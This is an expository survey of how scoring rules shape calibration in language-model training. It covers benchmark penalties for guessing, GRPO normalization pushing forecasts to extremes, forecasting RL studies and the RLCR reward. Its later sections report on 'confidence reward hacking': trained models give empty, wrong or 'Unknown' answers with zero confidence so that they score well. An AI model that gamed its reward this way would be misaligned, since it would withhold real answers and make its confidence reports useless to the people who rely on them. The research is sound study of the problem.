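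Most tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded replies as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies on a scale, and even there an admission of ignorance might score lower than a fair reply with invented details. A model that always guesses when unsure will rank above one that knows just as much but admits its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues conclude that new tests for false statements won't help much while the main ones keep rewarding guesses.

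Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $m$. Someone whose answer is right with probability $p$ expects $p-(1-p)m$. For answering to be worthwhile exactly when $p$ is above some threshold $t$, this has to be zero at $p=t$, which gives

$$
m=\frac{t}{1-t}.
$$

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The September 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) Some school and university entrance exams have used similar deductions. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because otherwise a cautious model would be best under some unstated penalties and a bold one under others. If the threshold is stated, one model can be best at every threshold.

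A single threshold is a very coarse scoring rule. It gives a reason to report honestly whether confidence is above or below $t$, but doesn't distinguish 76% from 99% when $t$ is 75%. Using many thresholds fills in the rest. Let a correct answer earn $1-t$ and a wrong one cost $t$, which keeps the same threshold, and suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence $q$ is above $t$. With $Y=1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average payment over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

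$$
\int_0^q (Y-t)\,dt=\tfrac12\bigl[Y-(q-Y)^2\bigr].
$$

For a given answer, only the Brier score inside the brackets depends on $q$, so a test that covers the whole range of thresholds is in effect scored by a strictly proper rule.

Training with one fixed penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing, but the reward would still be improper for the model's answer probabilities. In the example with A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, a threshold of 50% gives A an expected reward of 0.4, B −0.4, and "I don't know" 0, so the best policy is to answer A every time. With a threshold of 90%, the best policy is to abstain every time. The expected reward is still linear in the probabilities the model gives its responses, so training still pushes all the probability onto one response.

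The theorem is about test-takers who know the rubric and maximize their score. Tests influence models less directly, through developers who choose training methods that do well on them, though RLVR uses the same 0/1 grading as a reward. Even with RLVR, the pressure to guess can be weak. If a guess is right once in 365 tries, a group of 8 guesses contains a correct one only about 2% of the time, and in all other groups guessing and abstaining receive the same reward. The incentive is much stronger when a guess is right one time in four. Kalai and colleagues also cite studies in which preference training reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so post-training doesn't only encourage bluffing.

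### Other differences between pretraining and reinforcement learning

The measurements can't establish that base models are calibrated because log loss is proper, or that post-trained models are overconfident because their rewards aren't. They fit this explanation, but pretraining and post-training differ in much more than their scoring rules.

Reinforcement learning replaces the vast range of text used in pretraining, most of which the model sees only once, with a much smaller set of questions or prompts that it may see several times. The model also learns from its own replies instead of other people's text, and may receive a single number for a reply of several hundred tokens instead of a target at every token. If it never samples the right answer, the rewards give it no sign that the answer exists. Reasoning models also compute for much longer before they answer. Reinforcement learning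 often starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, and that stage can damage calibration without any reward.

Overconfidence can also arise under proper scoring rules. Antunes and colleagues trained their model with proper scores at every stage, on public data sets and a few thousand synthetic legal documents. On multiple-choice questions about new synthetic documents, its average confidence was 0.865 and its accuracy 0.678, with an ECE of 0.188. A fitted temperature lowered the ECE to 0.033. Researchers have found that models are similarly overconfident after RLHF and can be corrected the same way, but this model received no reinforcement learning.

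Extra computation can itself affect confidence. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trained a model that passes its internal state through the same 24 layers up to eight times before choosing among listed options. The model's probabilities were read after every pass, and each reading was trained with the sum of log loss and the Brier score. ECE was 0.082 after the third pass and 0.093 after the eighth, but this difference is about as large as the variation between the three training runs, so it is weak evidence of harm. The change in confidence is more interesting. Most answers had settled by the fourth pass, but confidence kept rising steadily even though the loss was the same at every pass. More than half of the test questions came from sources that were not in the training data, which may account for some of the remaining error.

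The explanations lead to different predictions. A model that has overfitted under log loss should be overconfident only on new questions, as the image classifiers were. Training on 0/1 rewards should make a model overconfident even with an endless supply of fresh questions, as long as it can't answer all of them, and its overconfidence should grow as training continues or as the penalty $\beta$ gets smaller.

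A more direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same questions, with the same sampling and amount of reasoning, and change only the reward, giving one copy $c_a$ and the other $c_a-q_a$. Any consistent difference in calibration would then come from the subtracted term. Antunes and colleagues expect a 0/1 reward to produce an overconfident model, but they did not train one for comparison.

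## Proper payments in reinforcement learning when the event is fixed

The 0/1 reward pushes a model towards a single response, which does no harm if that response is an honest probability. Suppose a model states a probability of rain tomorrow, and developers reward it with a proper score once they know whether it rained. Training still favours a single number, the probability of rain given what the model has read.

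Events that the model can't influence give the cleanest test of proper scoring rules in reinforcement learning, because the model's report affects only its reward. A model that rates its own answer can also change the answer. Even when the event is fixed and the reward is proper, the training algorithm can lead the model to exaggerate.

### Learning from sampled reports

A forecasting model usually reasons in words before it writes a number. Developers can't differentiate the score through those sampled words, so they use a policy-gradient method such as REINFORCE or GRPO, which needs only the score of each sampled reply.

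Let $\pi(q)$ be the probability that the model reports $q$, let $r(q,Y)$ be the payment after outcome $Y$, and let $p$ be the probability of the event given the evidence. The average payment for reporting $q$ is

$$
R(q)=p\,r(q,1)+(1-p)\,r(q,0).
$$

The model's overall average payment is $\bar R=\sum_q\pi(q)R(q)$, and its gradient is

$$
\nabla\bar R=\sum_q \pi(q)\,\bigl[R(q)-\bar R\bigr]\,\nabla\ln\pi(q).
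$$

The term in brackets is the advantage of report $q$, its average payment minus $\bar R$, the average over all the model's reports. A report with a positive advantage becomes more likely. Subtracting $\bar R$ makes single updates much less noisy but doesn't change the gradient, because the reports' probabilities always add up to 1. Under the log score every payment is negative, so without the subtraction an update would make every sampled report less likely, including the best one.

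Under a strictly proper rule, the truthful report has the highest average payment, so its advantage is positive until the model gives that report every time. The exact gradient therefore favours truthful reports. In practice, nobody knows $p$, and the algorithm must estimate each advantage from a few replies and one outcome.

### One payment, four algorithms

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compares four ways of estimating the advantage. Every run used the log score, so differences between the methods' results can't be due to the scoring rule.

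The first experiment used 10,000 synthetic questions in 20 categories, and a table instead of a real language model. Each category was assigned a true probability drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each question's outcome was drawn from its category's probability. For each category, the table held an adjustable probability of giving each report from 0.01 to 0.99.

In the second experiment, Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B on results from a large biological screen. Biologists had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down about 2,000 genes one at a time and measure how the cells responded. Each prompt named one of these genes and listed 15 others that mark a particular pattern of cell activity. The model had to state the chance, from 1% to 99%, that turning down the first gene had a strong effect on the pattern. Bereket and Leskovec balanced the data so that half the cases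 were strong effects, and they tested the model on genes it hadn't seen in training.

| Algorithm | Estimated advantage of a report | ECE, synthetic | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Payment minus a learned prediction of the average payment | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | Payment minus the mean payment of the other replies | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
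| GRPO without normalization | Payment minus the mean payment of the whole group | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GRPO | The same difference, divided by the group's standard deviation | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Three of the algorithms produced well-calibrated models, and standard GRPO produced an extremely overconfident one. On the synthetic data, the GRPO model reported 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. The true probabilities above 0.5 average about 0.75, so reports of 0.99 are about 0.24 too high on average. Reports of 0.01 are too low by about the same amount, which accounts for the size of the error. The AUROC falls because categories with true probabilities of 55% and 95% get the same report.

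A developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong with GRPO. If a report above 50% counts as a prediction that the event will happen, all four algorithms were right 75% of the time on the synthetic data and 67% or 68% of the time on the CRISPR data.

PPO and GRPO usually clip their updates, which limits how far the probability of a reply can move in one round and slightly biases the gradient. Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping as the cause of GRPO's poor calibration. On the synthetic data, they tried no clipping, normal clipping and very tight clipping. GRPO's ECE was 0.239 each time, and no other algorithm's rose above 0.008.

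Their choice of checkpoint exaggerates the contrast between GRPO and the three calibrated models on the CRISPR data. They evaluated all four at the point in training where the calibrated models had the best validation reward. GRPO's validation reward had started falling early in the run, so an earlier checkpoint would have looked better. But ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the fall, because it would have affected all four algorithms. GRPO was supposed to improve the log score but made it worse on new genes, while the other three kept improving on the same data until nearly the end.

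### Why normalization rewards exaggeration

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and, in a large group of replies, half report 0.7 and half report 0.9. The log score gives the following payments.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for reporting 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Payment for reporting 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |
| Advantage of 0.9 | +0.126 | −0.549 | −0.077 |
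| Advantage of 0.9 after normalization | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Without normalization, the report of 0.9 loses more than four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when it does, so its average advantage is about −0.077 and training makes it less likely. GRPO divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's payments for that outcome, which is 0.126 when the event happens and 0.549 when it doesn't. Every gain then counts as +1 and every loss as −1. The report of 0.9 is closer to the outcome 70% of the time, so its average advantage becomes $0.7-0.3=+0.4$, and training makes the report with the lower expected payment more likely.

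Normalization makes the reward favor whichever report is closer to the outcome more often. A proper rule needs occasional large penalties to offset the frequent small gains from exaggeration, and dividing by the group's standard deviation shrinks those penalties. Rewards of 1 and 0 with two possible answers avoid this problem because the group's standard deviation is the same whichever answer is right.

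In the general case, let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviations of the payments when the event does and doesn't happen. Bereket and Leskovec showed that, in large groups, normalization approximately gives the two outcomes weights of $1/\sigma_1$ and $1/\sigma_0$. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended this to any number of outcomes. They proved that the normalized update is locally the same as an honest update towards a wrong probability. With two outcomes, and ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the odds of this wrong target $\tilde p$ are

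$$
\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}.
$$

In the example the target is 0.911, although the truth is 0.7.

Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias in calculations with the Brier score and suspected that it affects strictly proper rules in general. A short calculation supports them for groups in which all the reports lie close to some value $q$. The standard deviations are then proportional to how steeply the payment changes at $q$ under each outcome. For someone who believes $q$, the expected payment of any smooth proper rule is flat at $q$, so $q\,r'(q,1)=-(1-q)\,r'(q,0)$. It follows that $\sigma_0/\sigma_1=q/(1-q)$ whichever rule the developer chose, and the target becomes

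$$
\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.
$$

If the true probability is 0.7 and the model has already learned to report about 0.7, the normalized update pulls its reports towards 0.845. Once they cluster there, the target moves to 0.927. Whenever the true probability is above 0.5, the target is higher than the current report, so the reports climb towards 1, and when it is below 0.5 they fall towards 0. GRPO produced this pattern on the synthetic data.

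Ye and colleagues point out that with three or more outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes, depending on the spread of payments under each outcome. Subtracting the group mean does not cause this distortion. Because the mean includes the report itself, subtracting it multiplies every average advantage by $1-1/G$ for a group of $G$ replies, which only makes the steps slightly smaller.

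### What a small error costs

Without the normalization, updates point in the right direction on average, but a proper rule penalizes small errors very lightly. Under the Brier score, misreporting a probability by $d$ raises the expected penalty by $d^2$, so reporting 0.75 when the truth is 0.70 raises it by only 0.0025. On any single event, the difference between the two reports' scores is much larger and often has the wrong sign. The report of 0.75 scores better by 0.0275 when the event happens, which is 70% of the time, and worse by 0.0725 when it doesn't.

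The standard deviation of this difference is 0.046, about 18 times its average. For the average to stand two standard errors above zero, the number of independent outcomes has to be

$$
n=\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.
$$

| Report when the truth is 0.70 | Average extra Brier loss | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 84 |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 336 |
| 0.75 | 0.0025 | about 1,340 |
| 0.71 | 0.0001 | 33,600 |

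Switching to the log score hardly helps. Telling 0.75 from 0.70 takes about 1,300 outcomes under that rule.

Like pretraining, reinforcement learning with a proper score should therefore remove large errors and leave small ones. Real questions also differ, so the model has to pool outcomes across questions it treats as similar. Sampling more replies per question doesn't provide more outcomes, since every reply in a group is scored against the same outcome.

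The flatness also means that a small extra term in the reward can move the best report a long way. Suppose a reward combines the Brier score with a bonus for sounding sure that rises linearly from 0 at a report of 0% to 0.1 at a report of 100%. The best report is then five percentage points too high, so someone who believes 70% should report 75%.

Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured the effect of noisy outcomes by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on grade-school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on the squared distance from the correct answer. In another, he treated the answer as a percentage and replaced it with a random outcome, so that an answer of 40 became 100 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise. In a third, the reward depended only on the reply's format.

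After 512 problems, the model trained on correct answers got about 75% of them exactly right. The model trained on random outcomes got about 65%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. This is no better than the 67.5% of the model given no information about the answers, which is unsurprising because distinguishing a report of 50% from one of 51% takes about 40,000 outcomes. The algorithm may also have contributed, since Levy used GRPO with normalization, which pushes reports towards 0 and 100 when the right answers lie in the middle. In a later note, he regrets using normalization and says that it weakens his results on outcome-based training.

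Levy also trained models on real questions that had already resolved, and they learned to answer 50% to every question. He blames noisy outcomes. Normalization doesn't obviously explain this failure, since it usually pushes reports toward the extremes. Training worked better when he replaced the outcomes with current prices from Polymarket, a prediction market. Traders there buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. The smallest model's average log score against these prices rose from −1.66 to −0.42, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024.

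A price contains far more information than a single yes-or-no outcome, so a model learns faster from it. But the score then rewards predicting the price, so the model also learns the market's mistakes. Levy measures success by agreement with the market, not with events.

### Training on what actually happened

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of 10,000 Polymarket questions. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. It saw each question only once, in date order, because it would have started memorizing the outcomes on a second pass.

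With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the normalization, the share was 7.9%. Bereket and Leskovec's analysis predicts a difference in this direction, but the shares alone don't prove overconfidence, since some events are nearly certain. The replies are stronger evidence. In one, the model called it extremely unlikely that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, then gave a probability of exactly 0.

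Removing the normalization caused some replies to switch between English and Chinese or break off into fragments. When the researchers later added 100,000 automatically generated questions, they also added penalties for gibberish, foreign text and missing explanations. These penalties depend on a reply's wording, not on the probability it reports, so they don't change which probability maximizes the model's expected reward.

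Ye and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison at a larger scale. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on questions with two or more possible outcomes. They used the Brier score as the reward in one pair of runs and the log score in another, and changed only the normalization within each pair. With normalization, both scores became steadily worse, whichever one was the reward. The share of questions on which the model's top-ranked outcome came true hardly changed. They then split the Brier score into two parts, which measure calibration and how well the forecasts separate different cases. Calibration accounted for most of the decline, and the forecasts had become too extreme.

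The bias therefore appears in a table of 20 categories, in models with 4 billion and 106 billion parameters, and under both common scoring rules.

### Five proper rules, one model

In theory, the choice among strictly proper rules should not matter, because they all give the same incentive. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with five of these rules. Each run used the same 7,076 training questions from news events, the same settings and 200 training steps. They left out the normalization to keep the rule's incentives intact, and they left out the usual penalty for departing from the starting model because it would have pulled the best report away from the truth.

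Two of the rules come from a family that lets the designer choose where on the probability scale to penalize errors most. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) puts most weight around 50%. The results are for 965 new questions.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
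| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Calibration improved under all five rules, but only slightly under Beta(8,8). A likely reason is that this rule is nearly flat at low probabilities. Only 27% of the training events happened, so most honest forecasts were well below 50%. Under Beta(8,8), the penalty for a small error near 10% is about 1/1,300 of the penalty for the same error near 50%. The rule is strictly proper over the whole scale, but it barely rewards a model for distinguishing 5% from 10%.

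The differences between the other four are probably too small to matter. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds for the log and Brier rewards. ECE ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 for the log reward and from 0.059 to 0.073 for the Brier reward. The original Brier-trained model had a lower Brier score than the original log-trained model, but over the three seeds the log-trained models did slightly better on average, even on the Brier score.

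Fitting a statistical model to the errors showed a more consistent difference. The log-trained models' forecasts varied less when the same question was repeated, while the Brier-trained models' forecasts contained more information about the outcomes. This estimate depends on the statistical model's assumptions, though its direction was the same for all three seeds.

The log score's unlimited penalty is a practical disadvantage in training. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic also trained GPT-OSS-120B, on about 10,000 questions. Training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because a bounded reward makes the gradient less noisy. Turtel and colleagues kept the log score's penalty finite by treating any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% and any above 99.9% as 99.9%, but the rule then no longer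 distinguishes between forecasts beyond the same limit.

### How calibrated the trained forecasters are

The newest models also search for their own evidence during training. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used a Brier reward to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 2,113 Polymarket questions. The model could search the web, read pages and look up financial data, and filters removed anything published after the forecast date. Calibration improved in this study too.

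| Study | Reward | Test questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | Brier, GRPO without normalization | 1,265 | 0.089 | 0.054 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | Brier, ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 1,265 | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Log, GRPO without normalization | 965 | 0.110 | 0.043 |
| Afifi and colleagues | Brier, GRPO | 265 | 0.185 | 0.128 |

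ReMax is another policy-gradient algorithm that subtracts a baseline and doesn't divide by a standard deviation.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster shows some error on a limited number of questions, so these figures can't reach zero. With ten equal bins and forecasts mostly in the middle of the scale, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.03 on 1,265 questions and about 0.07 on 265. The 2025 models are thus within two or three points of the error expected under perfect calibration. The model trained by Afifi and colleagues is clearly miscalibrated even after allowing for chance. If their version of GRPO kept the normalization, that could be part of the reason.

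Most of these tests use past events, so the answer may leak into the evidence. The researchers used date limits and additional language models to filter out leaks. *FutureWorld*, a training environment from 2026, avoids the problem by using unresolved questions and computing the reward after they resolve. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that for one prominent forecaster trained on news questions, nobody has yet tested whether the gains carry over to trading with real money or to tournaments against experts.

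### Against the crowd

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be less accurate than the market. In the 2025 test by Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.151. The best trained model scored 0.190, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and the untrained model scored 0.215. The market's ECE was 0.043, against 0.054 for the better-calibrated trained model. Training closed most of the gap with the market in calibration but less than half in Brier score.

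The researchers also simulated bets of one share on every question, with one cent added for costs. The two trained models made $52 and $54 on stakes of about $430, and o1 made $39. A less accurate forecaster can still profit if it is right often enough where it disagrees with the price. The ReMax model's profit came almost entirely from questions the market put between 40% and 60%. The researchers assumed that a trader could always buy at the last quoted price, which real traders often can't.

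Mantic tested its model on questions from a 2025 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Scores are based on the log of the probability given to the true outcome, scaled so that always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the average score from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison. Thinking Machines' post gives no calibration figure, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better calibration. Mantic's forecasting system had also beaten the Metaculus community and most professional forecasters in a tournament in autumn 2025, but using models without this training.

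The remaining gap to the crowd is partly a lack of information. Mantic's model gained about 7 points with prepared research and forecasting tools, and about 3 points without them. Ye and colleagues separated the gain from finding better articles from the gain from making better forecasts with them. They saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before and after training and gave them to different models, then scored the forecasts on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2. With the same articles, the trained model scored 0.058 to 0.060 better than the untrained one. The articles found by the trained model improved every model's score, including those of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. The trained model was also 0.035 better when it was given only the question, so some of the gain did not depend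 on evidence.

Their full system improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on this scale, where spreading the probability evenly over the outcomes scores 0.771. The crowd was still well ahead. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the true outcomes was about 1.5 times the trained model's, down from about twice the model's before training.

Afifi and colleagues emphasize that their model finished ahead of every frontier model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. But a forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25, which is better than all of these models. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those that the market priced between 10% and 90%. The market scored 0.189 on them. When the models could see the market price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market. A good score under those conditions mostly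 measures how closely a model copies the price.

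## Proper payments when the model also chooses the answer

A model that rates its own answers can get a better score by choosing answers that are easier to rate. Suppose developers ask a model for an answer and a confidence, and reward it only with the negative Brier score of the confidence. A model that gives its best answer, is right 70% of the time and writes "70%" loses 0.21 per question on average. If it replies "banana" to everything and writes "0%", it loses nothing, because each confidence is exactly right even though the answers are worthless.

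The Brier score is still proper when the model also chooses the answer, because the honest confidence has the best expected score for any given answer. But the best expected score also depends on the answer, and no answer can score better than one that is certain to be wrong and is given zero confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confidence reward hacking" for a model that answers wrongly or abstains because this makes its confidence easier to get right.

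In an extreme case, Damani and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to answer factual questions through RLVR and trained it further on the Brier score alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00.

### Adding the Brier score to the correctness reward

Their remedy is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It keeps the usual reward for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score. With $Y=1$ for a correct answer, $Y=0$ for a wrong one, and $q$ for the confidence the model writes, the reward is

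$$
R=Y-(q-Y)^2 .
$$

A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

It isn't obvious that this removes the incentive to answer "banana", since the Brier term still favours answers whose correctness is easy to predict. Take any answer that is right with probability $p$. The expected Brier score is $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

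$$
\mathbb{E}[R]=p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2 .
$$

The expected reward is highest at $q=p$, so the honest confidence is best whatever the answer. Honest reporting earns $p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$, so the model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating how likely that is. With honest confidence, "Banana" earns 0 because it has no chance of being right, while a guess with a 10% chance earns 0.01 on average.

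Kalai and colleagues proposed tests that penalize wrong answers. Averaging those tests over all thresholds gives this same reward, apart from a factor of two.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both relevant ones for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model had to reason, answer, discuss what might be wrong with its answer, and then write its confidence. The researchers left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can make models exaggerate under a proper score.

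They tested the models on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
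| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lost about one point of accuracy on HotpotQA and reduced the ECE to 0.03, about what sampling noise alone would produce for a perfectly calibrated model on 1,000 questions. The RLVR model was almost always near 100% confident, so its ECE equaled its error rate, 37%. Its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

However, RLVR didn't cause most of this overconfidence. The base model's written confidence already had an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA, and RLVR lowered that figure because the model got more questions right. The harm from RLVR is clearer on the other datasets, where accuracy barely changed but ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. RLCR therefore both prevented damage from reinforcement learning and gave the model a usable written confidence, which it had lacked after pretraining.

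The RLCR model also had a prompt asking it to discuss its uncertainty, so two tests separated the effect of the prompt from that of the reward. Giving the same prompt to the RLVR model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the discussion raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. The reward explains most of the improvement, and the discussion adds a little.

The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar questions. An ECE of 0.21 is about half the base model's, but still large. When the RLCR model gave different answers to the same question in different runs, its confidences in those answers often added up to more than 1, although only one answer could be right. The averages also hide variation between datasets. Even the RLVR model, which always wrote a high number, looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, because every method was right about 90% of the time there.

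RLCR's effect also depended on the starting model. On HotpotQA it lowered ECE from 0.38 under RLVR to 0.09 for OLMo 2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on math problems, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.10, against 0.26 for RLVR, with nearly the same accuracy. The separate confidence model, another 7-billion-parameter network, also reached 0.10. It is trained with log loss, which is also a proper score, to predict whether the RLVR model's answers are right, but it can't influence those answers.

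### The best-effort condition

Tan and colleagues worked out which other payments have the same property as RLCR. Let a model earn $f(q)$ for a correct answer with confidence $q$ and $g(q)$ for a wrong one. They set three conditions:

- A correct answer earns more the more confident it is, and a wrong one earns less.
- The payment is proper, so the honest confidence is best for any given answer.
- A model that reports honestly earns more the likelier its answer is to be right. They call this best effort.

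A short calculation turns the best-effort condition into one that is easy to check. An honest model with an answer that is right with probability $p$ earns

$$
W(p)=p\,f(p)+(1-p)\,g(p).
$$

Differentiating gives $f(p)-g(p)$ plus the effect of changing the report, $p\,f'(p)+(1-p)\,g'(p)$. For a proper payment the second part is zero, because the honest report is already the best one. So

$$
W'(p)=f(p)-g(p),
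$$

and the condition holds if a correct answer never earns less than a wrong answer with the same confidence. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, it is enough to compare them at a confidence of 0. Under RLCR the difference is $2q$, which is zero at $q=0$ and positive everywhere else. RLCR therefore only just passes the test.

If the Brier score has a weight $k$, the reward is $Y-k(q-Y)^2$. At a confidence of 0, a correct answer earns $1-k$ and a wrong one earns 0, so the condition fails for any $k$ above 1. The best expected reward is $p-kp(1-p)$. With $k=2$ this is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0 and 1/2. In that range, the model earns more by giving an answer it knows is wrong, such as "banana", with a confidence of 0, because that earns 0.

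The log score has a worse problem because its penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0, so no fixed bonus for correctness is large enough. With a bonus of 1 for a correct answer, the best expected reward is negative below $p\approx0.648$. The table shows what an honest model earns on average under each payment.

| Chance of being right | Brier only | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score |
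|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four payments are proper for the confidence and differ only in which answers they encourage. Only the payments in the second column keep increasing from top to bottom. Damani and colleagues had already shown that any bounded proper score works if the bonus for correctness is large enough. Tan and colleagues also allow the bonus to depend on the confidence. They prove that every payment meeting the weak form of the three conditions is a weighted average of Kalai-style tests over different thresholds, plus one constant for correct answers and another, no larger, for wrong answers.

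### Models that learned to give up

Tan and colleagues then trained models with good and bad payments to see whether the incentive to give up mattered in practice. They trained their main model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, separately on four sets of questions: HotpotQA, a harder version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, and two sets of math problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K. These are some of the resulting accuracies.

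| Payment | Meets best-effort condition | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes, weakly | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier only | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | Yes | 31.2% | 51.1% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | No | 31.9% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness + log score | No | 27.5% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
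| Correctness + 0.19 × log score | Except below 0.5% confidence | 31.4% | 53.3% | 20.9% | 65.4% |

On DeepMath, both double-weight Brier and the full log score reduced accuracy to almost nothing on easy and hard problems. On the modified HotpotQA, the model gave up more often on hard questions than on easy ones. Compared with the correctness reward, double-weight Brier reduced the number of correct answers by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The log score did more harm than double-weight Brier, as its higher threshold (0.648 versus 0.5) would suggest.

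The same two payments did almost no harm on ordinary HotpotQA, where the model could find all the evidence and was right about 65% of the time. Double-weight Brier did no harm on BigMath either, even on hard problems, where only 32% of answers were correct. The theory seems to predict that a model would give up on those problems, but the 32% may average problems it nearly always solves with problems it almost never solves. Double-weight Brier gives the strongest incentive to give up when the chance of success is 25%, and almost none when the chance is close to zero. A harmful payment may also have no effect because the model doesn't try giving up often enough to learn that doing so earns a higher payment.

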